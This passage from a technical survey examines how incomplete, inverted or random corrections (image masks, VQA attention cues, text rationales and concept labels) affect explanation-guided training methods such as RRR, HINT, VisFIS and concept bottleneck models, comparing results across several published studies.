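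The mask isn't neutral for HINT even on digits, because the reward formula pushes the model's map towards the blank rectangle and away from everything else, including the digit. HINT's average accuracy hardly changed, but the spread across training runs was about 8 points on digits and 16 on clothes. Somebody correcting a real model usually trains it only once, so the small average change is little reassurance that their model's accuracy will hold.

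### Incomplete masks

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that incomplete feedback works nearly as well as correct feedback for all methods, apart from a caveat about CE, and they take this as a sign that the methods can cope with real users. The percentages below, calculated for this reference, are one way to test that claim. Each is the gain with incomplete masks divided by the gain with correct ones.

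| Method | Share of the gain kept, digits | Share of the gain kept, clothes |
|---|---|---|
| RRR | 98% | 78% |
| RRR-G | 51% | 61% |
| RBR | 85% | 55% |
| CDEP | 98% | 91% |
| HINT | 100% | no gain with correct masks |
| CE | 34% | 12% |

The claim holds for RRR and HINT on digits. It also holds for CDEP, but CDEP did nearly as well on digits with masks that missed the square entirely, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of incomplete feedback. On clothes, RRR lost about a fifth of its gain and RBR almost half. Even RBR's 85% on digits looks worse as an error rate, which rose from 0.9% to 3.9%.

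CE suffered most because its added copies still contain half of the square in its original shade. On clothes it reached 61.7%, compared with 87.7% when the masks were correct. Its gain of 3.4 points there is barely distinguishable from no gain.

RRR-G lost about half of its gain on digits, and its spread rose from 0.7 points to about 6. This is more puzzling, because RRR-G works on a GradCAM map that is only about 8 cells wide in this network, so half of a small square should cover much the same cells as the whole square. The loss is possibly because the penalty adds up over the marked pixels, so marking half as many weakens it, while λ stays at the value that worked for full masks. RRR tolerates a wide range of λ, so this would affect it less. Nobody has tested this explanation.

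HINT's results on clothes are even stranger. Marking the whole garment lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, while marking half of it raised accuracy by 21 points, a gap much too large to be noise. If rewards are too weak to overcome the square, as the researchers suspect, it is unclear why rewarding half of the region was enough. Another guess is that a mask over a whole coat may cover so much of the image that, on such a coarse map, it hardly separates the coat from the corners, whereas a mask over half a coat leaves two corners clearly outside.

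Two other papers are relevant to the anomaly but don't resolve it. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023) also reports 58.2% accuracy for HINT with correct masks on clothes. But its accuracies for all six methods match the earlier ones to the decimal, so they probably come from the same runs and don't count as a replication. The paper's new experiments combine methods. Adding HINT to RRR, with correct masks for both, left accuracy on clothes at 89.4%, the same as RRR alone, and lowered it on digits from 98.8% to 94.4%.

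In *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022) compared masks on the garment with masks on the square, also using Fashion-MNIST with decoy squares. Accuracy was 85.2% with the first and 85.5% with the second. The uncorrected model scored 87.7%, so the squares can't have misled it much, and the experiment can't show whether rewarding attention to the garment removes a shortcut. Even accurate masks can therefore lower accuracy by about two points where the shortcut does little harm, and a small drop after a faulty correction may come partly from correcting explanations at all. The researchers warn that accurate annotations can't always be expected in practice.

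The benchmark's incomplete masks differ from those a careless annotator would produce, and it is unclear whether they are easier or harder to learn from. They always leave out the same half of the square, so the unmarked half remains a reliable shortcut on every image. A person would more likely miss the top on one image and a side on the next, and the masks together might then cover the whole square. But a person might also miss the square completely on many images while marking part of it on others, and the benchmark doesn't include such a mixture.

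### Explanation weights and the number of masks

RRR was the most stable method over the range of λ that Friedrich and colleagues tried. Its best λ was 10 on digits and 100 on clothes, while RBR's was 100,000 on both datasets. HINT's best λ was 1,000 on digits and 0.1 on clothes, a 10,000-fold difference, although the network and image size were the same. CDEP's best λ was at the top of the range, so a higher one might have worked better.

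The researchers did not repeat the faulty-mask runs at other values of λ, so a method's apparent robustness may depend partly on the value that worked well for it with good masks.

They also tested how many correct masks each method needs by giving masks to a random subset of the training images. Accuracy rose with the number of masks for every method, but RRR needed only a few dozen to overcome the square. This is roughly one mask per thousand training images, so most random batches of 256 images would contain no mask. CE needed considerably more masks than the other methods.

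If a few dozen good masks can change what a model relies on, a few dozen bad ones might too. An annotator who misunderstood what a 1 in a mask means could produce that many in an afternoon. But the experiment doesn't show that bad masks would have this effect. Its masks didn't contradict each other, and they all marked an object that looks much the same in every image. The strokes of a digit vary far more, so a few masks on strokes may generalise less well than a few on squares. In a real project, correct masks would also counteract the bad ones.

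Weight decay is another reason to be cautious about results with few masks. When Ghitu and colleagues reduced the share of images with masks and kept all other settings the same, accuracy hardly changed for any method that used weight decay. They suspect that weight decay caused much of the improvement that earlier studies credited to masks. When they instead reduced weight decay in proportion to the masks, RRR got worse rapidly as masks became scarce. The strongest version of their own method, which computes a guaranteed upper limit on the gradients, continued to perform well on Decoy MNIST until no masks were left.

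This objection probably doesn't apply fully to the earlier benchmark. RRR gained only about a point there with empty masks and nearly 20 with correct ones, so most of the gain must have come from the masks. Still, the objection is a reason for anyone testing a few bad masks to include a run with no masks and the same weight decay.

### What the benchmark left out

The benchmark contains no mistaken or malicious masks, except any that may overlap the garments. A method that ignores a rectangle on a blank margin may still be easily misled by a mask on the one feature that matters.

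The benchmark also never mixed good and bad masks in the same run. It tests what happens when all the masks are faulty, while a real project is more likely to have 5% or 20% of them wrong. We can't estimate results for those error rates by interpolating linearly between the all-good and all-bad runs, particularly for a method like RBR, which seems either to work or to collapse.

The researchers suspected that the skin-lesion photographs contained extra shortcuts, so they tested faulty masks only on 28×28-pixel images, with one small network. The ranking of methods may not carry over to larger networks. In *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023) trained an 18-layer network on chest X-rays with text tags in the corners and found that the tags could reappear in its deeper layers after training with RRR or RBR, the two methods that had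 looked strongest on shallower networks.

### Later experiments with faulty masks

The experiment by Ghitu and colleagues described above comes closest to a dose-response test of wrong penalties, because it varied the percentage of faulty masks for each of four kinds of fault. On the worst group of images, the uncorrected model scored 22.4% on Decoy MNIST and 48.4% on the skin images with an added coloured patch. With correct masks, the strongest version of their method reached 94.7% and 78.1%.

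Ghitu and colleagues' finding that shrunken masks do little harm agrees with the result for RRR on digits. They also report that misplaced masks do harm, whereas the earlier benchmark found RRR robust to them. These results are compatible because the studies use different baselines. The earlier benchmark compares the model with one trained without corrections, while Ghitu and colleagues compare it with one trained on correct masks. A misplaced mask that has no effect therefore counts as a success in the first comparison and a large loss in the second.

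Misplaced masks did less damage than enlarged ones, which the researchers attribute to high gradients in the wrongly marked places partly offsetting the error. They advise practitioners to worry more about the quality of masks than the quantity, but their results suggest a narrower rule, that practitioners should avoid marking true evidence.

For methods that reward a region, enlarging a mask has the opposite meaning, because it marks some of the background as relevant. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) tested this on ordinary photographs in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*. They enlarged the boxes around objects by 10%, 25% or 50% during training and measured how well the model's explanations stayed on the objects.

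The effect of enlarging the boxes depended on the loss. The L1 loss compares the explanation with the box pixel by pixel and pushes the model to highlight the whole box evenly, including any extra background. Results with this loss got steadily worse as the boxes grew. The Energy loss only requires a large share of the highlighting to fall somewhere inside the box, so the model can ignore the extra background. Enlarging the boxes by 50% barely affected its results. The simplified HINT in the earlier benchmark also compares its map with the mask pixel by pixel, so it may well have the same weakness as L1.

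These measurements show where a model's explanations point, but better explanations don't necessarily make a model more accurate when a shortcut fails. Rao and colleagues measured accuracy in a separate test, but with boxes of the normal size. They used Waterbirds-100, a dataset of composite pictures in which every waterbird in the training set appears over water and every landbird over land. With boxes on a random 1% of the training images, accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the Energy loss and to 51.1% with L1. A small number of corrections can change a model's behaviour on photographs as well, at least when the corrections are right.

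Other faulty masks come from imperfect models rather than deliberate corruption. Zhang and colleagues trained a "teacher" network on a small clean dataset, as little as 1% of the original training images. The teacher marked as irrelevant every pixel that its output was not very sensitive to, and a second network was trained with those masks. Such masks will often cover real evidence that the teacher does not use. The researchers report that their method, which penalises the network's internal activations at the marked places, still performs well with these masks on digits and on two sets of X-rays.

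That result is encouraging but hard to compare with the damage from enlarged masks. A teacher may overlook a feature because it isn't very useful, in which case the second network loses little by ignoring it. An annotator's mistakes may involve more useful features. The size of the teacher's training set is also only an indirect measure of how many of its marks are wrong.

*Inference Dynamics* (2026), which also uses Waterbirds images, tests the widest range of mask errors: eroded, enlarged and shifted masks, masks with missing pieces, and masks with extra regions. But these masks guide a change to the network's internal state while it classifies an image, so the experiment tests how well that procedure tolerates errors, not how a model learns from corrections. No experiment from 2026 appears to train an image classifier on deliberately corrupted masks, and none from any year appears to measure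 accuracy as a growing share of masks wrongly mark the true evidence while the rest remain correct.

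## Why do random or irrelevant corrections sometimes help as much as good ones?

CDEP's gain from masks that missed the shortcut closely resembles an earlier result, from 2020, in visual question answering (VQA). A VQA model receives a picture and a question about it, such as "Is this food sweet?", and picks an answer from a large fixed set.

VQA models can often answer a question without using the picture, for example by answering "no" to a type of question whose right answer was usually "no" in the training data. The VQA-CP test exposes this shortcut because the answer frequencies for each type of question differ between training and testing. In its second version, VQA-CPv2, the more frequent answer to yes/no questions is "no" in training and "yes" in testing.

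People can't mark this shortcut on a picture, because it lies in the words of the question. They instead mark the regions of the picture that matter, hoping that a model that uses those regions will rely less on the question alone.

Selvaraju and colleagues designed HINT for this purpose. Wu and Mooney's self-critical reasoning (SCR), also from 2019, is a looser version that requires only a division of regions into important and unimportant. It penalises the model if an unimportant region affects the right answer more than an important one does. In a second phase, it penalises the model if the region that matters most for the right answer matters even more for a wrong one. Both methods start from a score for each region, which VQA researchers call a cue. HINT's cues come from human attention maps and SCR's from people's written explanations.

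### Random cues on VQA-CP

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, trained both methods on deliberately bad cues. They made inverted cues by subtracting each human score from 1, so that the most important region became the least important. This amounts to making every correction wrong. They made random cues by drawing each score uniformly between 0 and 1, either once or afresh in every epoch. In each case they started with UpDn, a standard VQA model already trained on labels alone, and trained it further on the questions that had cues. The table gives average accuracies over five runs, in per cent. VQAv2 is a similar dataset without the shift in answer frequencies.

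| Cues | HINT, shifted test | SCR, shifted test | HINT, training data | SCR, training data | HINT, VQAv2 | SCR, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

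On the shifted test, the quality of the cues made no visible difference. The researchers checked this by sampling 5,000 separate groups of test questions, averaging each group's accuracy over the five runs and applying Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal variances. Every comparison between two kinds of cue gave a p-value of at least 0.3, while every comparison with UpDn gave a p-value that rounded to zero. A high p-value doesn't prove that two methods are equal, and averaging over the runs hides the variation between them. But even if the 0.2-point gap between human and inverted cues in HINT is real, inverted cues still produced about 98% of the gain from human cues.

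Shrestha and colleagues also measured how often two models were both right or both wrong on the same question. By this measure, HINT with human cues agreed with the versions with inverted or random cues on 90% to 92% of questions, and with UpDn on 84%. They take this as a sign that all the versions work in much the same way. But the two versions with random cues agreed with each other on 97%, so human cues may have changed some answers. This is hard to confirm without knowing how often two runs with the same cues agree.

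### Where the gain came from

Almost all of the improvement came from yes/no questions. UpDn answered 41.1% of these correctly on the shifted test, which is worse than chance. HINT raised this to 65.2% with human cues, 67.2% with inverted cues and about 67% with random cues. Accuracy on questions with numerical answers stayed between 11% and 14% throughout, although counting requires a model to look at the picture.

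SCR's overall score was the same with random cues as with human ones, but its scores differed by question type. Random cues did better on yes/no questions (74.7% against 70.3%) and worse on questions that need neither a yes/no answer nor a number (45.1% against 48.0%). UpDn scored 47.2% on that second group, so random cues lowered the score there and human cues did not.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, meaning anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Accuracy on the training data fell by 8 to 14 points with every kind of cue. In their account, the extra loss makes the model forget the answer frequencies it learned in training, which helps on a test where those frequencies are wrong.

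They tested this idea by discarding the cues altogether. Their replacement pushes the score of every possible answer towards zero, including the right one:

$$L=\text{BCE}(P(A),A_{gt})+\lambda\,\text{BCE}(P(A),\mathbf 0)$$

Here $P(A)$ contains the model's scores for all the answers, each between 0 and 1, and $A_{gt}$ contains the correct scores. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, measures how far the scores are from their targets. This version reached 48.9% on the shifted test when trained on a fixed 1% of the data, and 48.2% when trained on all of it. The loss contains no information about pictures, but it did as well as one built on human attention.

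The formula doesn't explain why this works, however, as a short calculation made for this reference shows. Suppose that the correct score of some answer averages t over all the training examples with a given input. The part of the loss that depends on the model's score s for that answer is

$$-t\log s-(1-t)\log(1-s)-\lambda\log(1-s)$$

and its minimum is at s = t/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, every score is half of what it would otherwise be. The answer with the highest score stays the same, so a model flexible enough to reach this minimum would give exactly the same answers as before. General shrinkage, which lowered the error of the linear model with half its masks wrong, is thus not enough when only the top answer counts. Something has to weaken the influence of the question more than that of the picture. This might happen because the network isn't flexible enough, or because training stops early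 (the researchers report accuracy after eight epochs), but they didn't investigate which. "Regularisation" describes the pattern well without quite explaining it.

### The cost on ordinary data

Forgetting how often each answer appeared in training lowers accuracy when those frequencies also hold in the test data. On VQAv2, human cues lowered accuracy by 3.1 points for both methods. Random cues lowered HINT's accuracy by about 5 points and inverted cues lowered SCR's by 5.3, although SCR did as well with random cues as with human ones. The quality of the cues therefore changed accuracy by up to about two points on ordinary data, though it made no difference on shifted data in the same experiment. The training loss that uses no cues lowered accuracy the least, to between 62.4% and 62.6%.

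Even human cues did little to make the models rely on the right image regions. For 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's, the region that most influenced the answer was not among the three ranked highest in the human cues. The other versions did worse. The rank correlation between the model's importance scores and people's was 0.10 for HINT with human cues, about 0.05 for HINT with random cues, and 0.01 for UpDn.

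This limits what one can conclude about wrong corrections, because HINT and SCR barely followed the cues and so gained little from their content. A model that did follow its cues might improve for the intended reason if they were good, and might well get worse if they were inverted.

### A method that random masks do harm

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, found that human masks helped and random masks hurt. Their method, also called VisFIS, adds four terms to the ordinary prediction loss, all based on masks that say which objects in the picture matter for the question:

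- Sufficiency hides the irrelevant objects and trains the model to give the right answer from the rest.
- Uncertainty hides the relevant objects and trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all the answers.
- Invariance penalises the importance that the model gives to irrelevant objects.
- Alignment rewards the model when its importance scores resemble the person's.

They used three datasets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes with exact masks. GQA has photographs and questions generated by a program, which also identifies the relevant objects. VQA-HAT has photographs, questions written by people, and masks based on the same human attention maps that HINT uses. For each dataset, they made an ordinary test set and a shifted one with a different mix of questions. The table shows UpDn's accuracy in per cent.

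| Training | CLEVR-XAI, ordinary | CLEVR-XAI, shifted | GQA, ordinary | GQA, shifted | VQA-HAT, ordinary | VQA-HAT, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 71.37 | 36.80 | 51.82 | 31.80 | 37.53 | 28.76 |
| Random hiding, no masks | 71.72 | 39.08 | 51.59 | 31.65 | 37.99 | 29.34 |
| HINT, human masks | 71.32 | 37.96 | 51.38 | 31.99 | 36.93 | 27.38 |
| SCR, human masks | 71.48 | 37.31 | 51.54 | 31.61 | 37.24 | 28.26 |
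| VisFIS, human masks | 72.82 | 43.78 | 54.81 | 34.88 | 38.75 | 31.21 |
| VisFIS, random masks | 69.70 | 33.28 | 49.82 | 29.93 | 37.16 | 27.51 |

With human masks, VisFIS improved accuracy on both kinds of test set, so it can't have worked only by making the model forget. With random masks, accuracy on shifted data was 3.5 points lower than the uncorrected model's on CLEVR-XAI and 1.9 points lower on GQA. On VQA-HAT it was about 1.3 points lower, which is roughly the margin of error.

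The second row of the table is the regularisation control. It hides a new random selection of objects each time the model sees a picture, without using any masks. On CLEVR-XAI, this gained 2.3 points on shifted data, about a third of VisFIS's 7.0-point gain. The other 4.7 points presumably come from the information in the masks. On GQA, random hiding gained nothing, so all of VisFIS's 3.1-point gain seems to come from the masks.

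Ying and colleagues then gave random masks to one term at a time on CLEVR-XAI and correct masks to the other three. Shifted accuracy fell from 43.78% to 36.70% with random sufficiency masks, 39.58% with random alignment masks and 41.87% with random uncertainty masks. It did not fall with random invariance masks, where it was 44.20%. Invariance penalizes marked features, much as RRR does, and RRR similarly tolerated arbitrary masks on digits, though here three sets of correct masks were also counteracting the random one.

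Sufficiency is probably so vulnerable because a random mask often hides the object that the question is about. The model must still give the right answer, and it can do so only by relying on the words of the question or memorising the example, so the mask trains it to use these shortcuts. The random masks stayed the same throughout training, so any evidence they hid stayed hidden. In the control without masks, the hidden objects changed every time, and accuracy rose instead of falling. For HINT and SCR, which hide nothing, keeping the random cues fixed made no difference.

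### Why the two studies disagree

The difference between the methods can explain only part of the conflict. HINT gained 8 points on shifted data in Shrestha and colleagues' experiments, but hardly anything in Ying and colleagues' experiments, even with human masks. Ying and colleagues' experiments therefore couldn't show whether random masks match a large gain from human ones.

The choice of settings may explain this. Ying and colleagues chose theirs by accuracy on ordinary validation data, which gave an explanation weight of 0.001 for both HINT and SCR. Shrestha and colleagues used a weight of 2 for HINT, and 3 and then 1,000 for the two phases of SCR. The two implementations may scale the loss differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But a setting that loses 3 points on ordinary data to gain 8 on shifted data would never be chosen by its accuracy on ordinary data. Ying and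 colleagues would therefore have rejected the kind of regularisation that Shrestha and colleagues observed. Nobody seems to have tested this by running both selection rules on the same data.

The types of question also differ. The VQA-HAT figures in the table leave out yes/no and number questions, while yes/no questions produced nearly all of the gain on VQA-CPv2. This can't fully explain the difference in results, because HINT was still a point below the uncorrected model when Ying and colleagues included every type of question.

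Another difference is the number of masks. Human attention maps were available for only 9% of the questions in VQA-CPv2, whereas Ying and colleagues could use masks on 92% to 99% of their training questions. Having more masks increases the influence of both good and bad corrections.

A method that hardly uses the content of its masks is safe from bad ones, but it also wastes the information in good ones. On this reading, the two studies are compatible, and HINT's insensitivity to inverted cues is not desirable robustness.

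A later experiment on image classifiers partly supports this reading. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested the four VisFIS terms separately, with correct masks, on pictures of clothes pasted onto photographic backgrounds. The shortcut was a coloured patch, the background or a tint over the whole picture. When the shortcut stopped working, sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. Invariance and alignment raised it by at most 1.6 points, even though they moved up to 14 percentage points more of the explanation onto the object.

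The gains are somewhat optimistic, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each λ by its accuracy on the shifted test set. The ranking also depends on the data. On CLEVR-XAI, alignment alone gained 4.8 points on shifted data and sufficiency alone gained 4.1. Sufficiency also did less well against the tint, because hiding the background leaves the tint on the clothes.

### Were the good cues any good?

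Comparing human cues with random ones assumes that the human cues were right. People mark regions of a picture, but most VQA models receive a list of objects that a detector has found in it. Researchers usually match marks to objects by overlap, so a detected object counts as relevant if its box covers enough of the marked region, even if the detector has misidentified the object.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, measured how often this goes wrong on GQA. Only 30% of the training questions came with a list of objects that contained everything needed for the answer. Overlap marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, but only 2.6 of these had the right content, so more than half of the supposedly good marks were wrong.

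They then repaired the data by describing each object with word vectors for its name and attributes, which let them check the content, and by adding or correcting the missing objects in the training data. They trained UpDn with marks based on overlap alone ("loose") or on both overlap and content ("exact"). The table gives percentage accuracy on the shifted test questions for which the detector had found all the evidence.

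| Method | Original objects, loose marks | Repaired objects, loose marks | Repaired objects, exact marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cues | 55.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| VisFIS | 57.6 | 66.4 | 68.8 |
| HINT | 54.8 | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| SCR | 56.1 | 63.9 | 64.3 |

VisFIS gained 1.7 points over the model without cues in the original conditions and 6.3 in the repaired ones. With loose marks on repaired objects, it gained 3.9 points, about three fifths of its gain with exact marks. HINT and SCR gained roughly nothing in the original conditions and less than 2 points in the repaired ones, and without a measure of spread it's hard to tell how much of that is noise.

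VisFIS helped LXMERT, a larger transformer model, with exact marks but not with loose ones. With repaired objects, the model scored 69.9% without cues, 72.7% with exact marks and 68.5% with loose marks. This is close to a direct test of corrections that wrongly mark irrelevant things as relevant, because the pictures and questions were identical. The comparison is imperfect because loose marks are graded by the amount of overlap, while exact marks are all or nothing.

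These results answer part of the challenge from Shrestha and colleagues, because the content of the marks clearly mattered for VisFIS. But Reich and Schultz did not test random cues, so we can't tell how much of the small gain from HINT or SCR depended on good cues. The benefit also did not appear consistently on VQA-HAT. The available annotations for those photographs cover only 80 kinds of object, and many of the questions need common sense, so it is often unclear which objects an exact mark should include.

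The test may also have hidden the value of good cues. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) argue that a test of grounding (reliance on the relevant parts of the picture) should be nearly impossible to answer correctly without grounding. VQA-CPv2 fails this requirement, since the UpDn model answered 36% of its questions correctly with bad grounding and only 14% correctly with good grounding. If most correct answers don't require the right region, teaching a model to find that region can't raise the score much.

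A stricter test, GQA-AUG, changes the relevant object in the model's input, for example from a cat to a dog, but keeps the question the same. On this test, the share of questions that models answered correctly with bad grounding fell to between 3% and 6%. UpDn scored 16.3% before training on repaired objects and 64.4% after. The experiments compare models and inputs, but they don't compare good cues with bad ones, so they don't show whether random cues would help at all on such a test.

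### Controls for an experiment on wrong corrections

Corrections give a model information, but using them also adds a loss term and often more training. An experiment on wrong corrections has to separate the effect of the information from the effects of the added loss and training.

An empty mask leaves a penalty method with its ordinary loss, but it still affects some other methods. In the squared-error version of HINT, it pushes the whole map towards zero, and in VisFIS's sufficiency term it would hide the entire picture. The equivalent run for these methods switches off the extra loss and keeps everything else, including the additional epochs and the choice of training examples. Shrestha and colleagues report no such run, so further training on the questions with cues may account for some of the 8 points.

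Random masks should match the real ones in number and size, since a bigger mask usually has a bigger effect wherever it is placed. Swapping masks between images achieves this, but the swapped masks can still contain real information. In Decoy MNIST, for example, the grey square sits in a random corner, so a swapped mask would still cover it about one time in four.

Text has a similar problem. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to rate conversations and found that adding certain kinds of random word sequences to the labels helped. They attribute this to regularisation. However, the sequences shared vocabulary with the real explanations, so a word such as "repetitive" might still have hinted at a low rating. According to *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), swapping explanations between examples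 usually lowers performance when the explanations appear only in the prompt and the model is not trained on them.

Inverted masks are a better test than random ones of whether a method uses the corrections. They contain the same information as the correct masks, with its meaning reversed, so a method that uses this information should do worse with them than with random masks. On VQA-CPv2, HINT scored 48.0% with inverted cues and 48.1% with random ones, which is good evidence that it hardly used the cues. Ying and colleagues tested random masks but not inverted ones.

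A matched regulariser shows how much improvement is possible without masks. It should lower training accuracy by about as much as the masks do and get as much tuning. Ying and colleagues tuned λ with human masks and presumably kept the same values for random ones. Reusing those values is a fair way to measure the effect of trusting bad masks, but it may understate how well random masks could work as a regulariser. Testing each kind of mask over a range of λ would measure both.

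Researchers should report training accuracy, as Shrestha and colleagues recommend, as well as accuracy on ordinary and shifted test sets. For VQA, it also helps to report each question type separately, because a gain on yes/no questions can hide a loss on other types. Researchers should decide beforehand how they will choose settings and use the same rule for every kind of mask, because choosing them on ordinary data can remove the regularisation effect and choosing them on shifted data can exaggerate it.

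## Do errors in highlighted words and concept labels do similar damage?

Most methods for correcting image classifiers leave every pixel visible, so training on the labels can partly offset a bad mask. Some text models are more restricted because they predict the label only from words that another network has selected. Concept bottleneck models are even more restricted because they predict it only from a list of named attributes, such as the colour of a bird's wings. In both kinds of model, a wrong mark or attribute can remove evidence the model needs.

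### How highlighted words enter training

A rationale is the set of words that a person marks as evidence for a label. Explanation regularisation is a reward method for text that uses rationales. It adds a loss that compares the model's importance score for each word with the person's marks, usually 1 for evidence and 0 for everything else. *ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared six such losses.

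The other way uses two networks. An extractor selects words, and a predictor sees only those words. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, trained both together with the loss

$$L=L_{\text{label}}(y,\hat y)+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L_{\text{mark}}(\alpha_i,\hat\alpha_i)$$

where $N$ is the number of words, $\alpha_i$ is 1 if the person marked word $i$, and $\hat\alpha_i$ is the extractor's choice. If the extractor learns to leave out a word that matters, the predictor can't get it back.

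### Missing words and surplus words

Carton and colleagues measured how much a rationale can be corrupted before it stops being useful. They used MultiRC, a dataset of short passages, each with a question and an answer to judge true or false. A trained BERT model (a language model from 2018) judged 68% of the answers correctly from the full passage and 74% from the human rationale alone. The researchers then removed random words from the rationales, added random words from the rest of the passage, or made both changes.

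The rationales kept their advantage over the full passage until about 40% of their words were missing. Adding the same number of extra words did much less harm. Ghitu and colleagues found extra marks more harmful than missing ones on images, but their masks marked what the model should ignore, while a rationale marks what it should use. In both experiments, errors that took true evidence away from the model did more harm.

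The lengths of the texts also help explain the difference. An average MultiRC passage has 336 words and word pieces, of which the rationale contains 52. If surplus words doubled the rationale's length, more than two thirds of the passage would still be hidden. Adding all the remaining words would only return BERT to the full passage, where it scores 68%, whereas removing the whole rationale would leave it with no passage to read.

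A model can probably ignore extra highlighted words more easily when they are random than when an annotator chose them. In one passage, a girl calls her five friends about a party, and some of them can't come. If the question is how many people she called, a sentence about a friend who can't come is more likely to mislead the model than random words are.

Even intact human rationales sometimes misled BERT. It answered incorrectly from 26% of them, and it would have answered 27% of those cases correctly from the full passage. Compared with the full passage, the rationales changed about 7% of all answers from right to wrong and about 13% from wrong to right, according to a calculation made for this reference, which gives the net gain of 6 points. Both adding and removing words improved accuracy on the misleading rationales, but this is weak evidence that corruption makes them better, because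 BERT's accuracy on this group was 0% by definition and could only rise.

This experiment corrupted the input of a trained model, so it measures how much useful information the marks contain, not what a model would learn from bad marks. The difference matters because training on intact rationales helped much less than showing them to BERT. The standard two-network model scored 67.0%, slightly below the 68.1% of BERT trained on labels alone.

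The best of 72 variants reached 71.2%. It penalised missed words more heavily than surplus ones, selected whole sentences, and tagged unselected words instead of hiding them. Its extractor found 78% of the words people had marked, compared with 53% for the standard model, although more than half of the words it selected were surplus. This fits the idea that missing words do more damage than surplus ones, but the predictor also received the unselected words, which would have made any omission less harmful.

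### Training on crude or partial rationales

Joshi and colleagues trained models on rationales that no careful annotator would produce. For sentiment in film reviews, they marked every word on a list of 170,000 emotionally loaded words and phrases, whatever its role in the sentence, so "bad" would be marked even in "not bad".

These crude marks worked about as well as human ones on reviews from other sources. With one of the better losses, accuracy on a set of long film reviews was 95.8% with the word list, 95.5% with human rationales and 89.8% for the uncorrected model. On restaurant reviews, the figures were 94.1%, 94.6% and 92.1%, in the same order. The word list did less well on artificial sentences that test particular skills, such as handling negation. Several models trained on human rationales failed less often on these than the uncorrected model, but only one trained with the word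 list did. The comparison did not include a random word list, so some of the gain may have come from regularisation, as in the experiments with random cues for visual questions.

Results with missing rationales are hard to interpret. When a random 5%, 15% or 50% of the training examples had human rationales, accuracy on the long film reviews was 92.4%, 86.2% and 89.8%. Each figure is an average of three runs, with a standard deviation of about 3 to 6 points. When the human rationales instead covered the half of the examples on which the uncorrected model was least confident, accuracy fell to 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 19 points. None of those rationales was deliberately wrong. In an experiment on bad rationales with only three runs, researchers could easily mistake this kind of instability for damage from the rationales.

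The clearest harm came from marking some words correctly and the rest indiscriminately. Hate-speech classifiers often react to the mere mention of a group, such as "Muslim" or "gay". Joshi and colleagues marked these words as unimportant and all other words as important. They measured how much the false-alarm rate for each group differed from the overall rate. On posts from the forum used for training, this gap was 1.11 for the uncorrected model and between 1.39 and 2.18 for models trained with four of the five losses they tried. The same four losses also widened the gap on both of the other datasets, though some of the differences are within the noise. Accuracy on the forum posts hardly changed, so it would not have revealed the problem.

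The fifth loss narrowed the gap on all three datasets, to 0.56 on the forum posts. It requires only that words marked important outrank the others, whereas the other four losses push the score of every marked word, including "the" and "of", towards 1. The surplus marks are therefore a likely cause of the harm, which matches what Rao and colleagues found with enlarged boxes on photographs. But on the long film reviews the fifth loss scored 84.5%, below the uncorrected model, though with a spread of 10 points.

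Researchers working with larger language models often put rationales in the prompt instead. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) is about faulty examples of step-by-step reasoning in prompts. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so an error in one of these examples affects only answers to prompts that contain it.

### Wrong attribute labels in training

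A concept bottleneck model first predicts named attributes, then predicts the label from those attributes alone. If it classifies an animal as a zebra, its explanation is the attributes it predicted, such as stripes and four legs. People can correct this explanation during training by labelling the attributes of each image, or at test time by changing a predicted attribute and letting the model predict the label again.

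*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025) flipped each yes/no attribute label in the training data with a fixed probability. It used two datasets, CUB (200 bird species, 112 attributes) and AwA2 (50 animals, 85 attributes). The main experiments trained the attribute predictor and the final layer separately, both from the annotations. The table gives average accuracies over three runs, in per cent.

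| Labels flipped | CUB, attributes | CUB, species | AwA2, attributes | AwA2, animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5 | 74.3 | 78.5 | 86.5 |
| 10% | 93.8 | 57.7 | 78.4 | 85.5 |
| 20% | 91.6 | 50.3 | 78.1 | 82.3 |
| 30% | 89.1 | 23.3 | 77.3 | 77.1 |
| 40% | 85.4 | 4.0 | 75.3 | 41.9 |

The researchers also corrupted the species labels. Wrong attribute labels alone did almost as much damage as wrong attribute and species labels together, while wrong species labels alone did little.

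On CUB, species accuracy fell by 16.6 points when 10% of labels were wrong, and the model was almost useless at 40%. AwA2 was much less sensitive. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) used the same flip rates and also found significant losses on every dataset except AwA2. This may be because AwA2 has about 750 images per animal, including test images, while CUB has only about 30 training images per species, which gives random errors less chance to average out.

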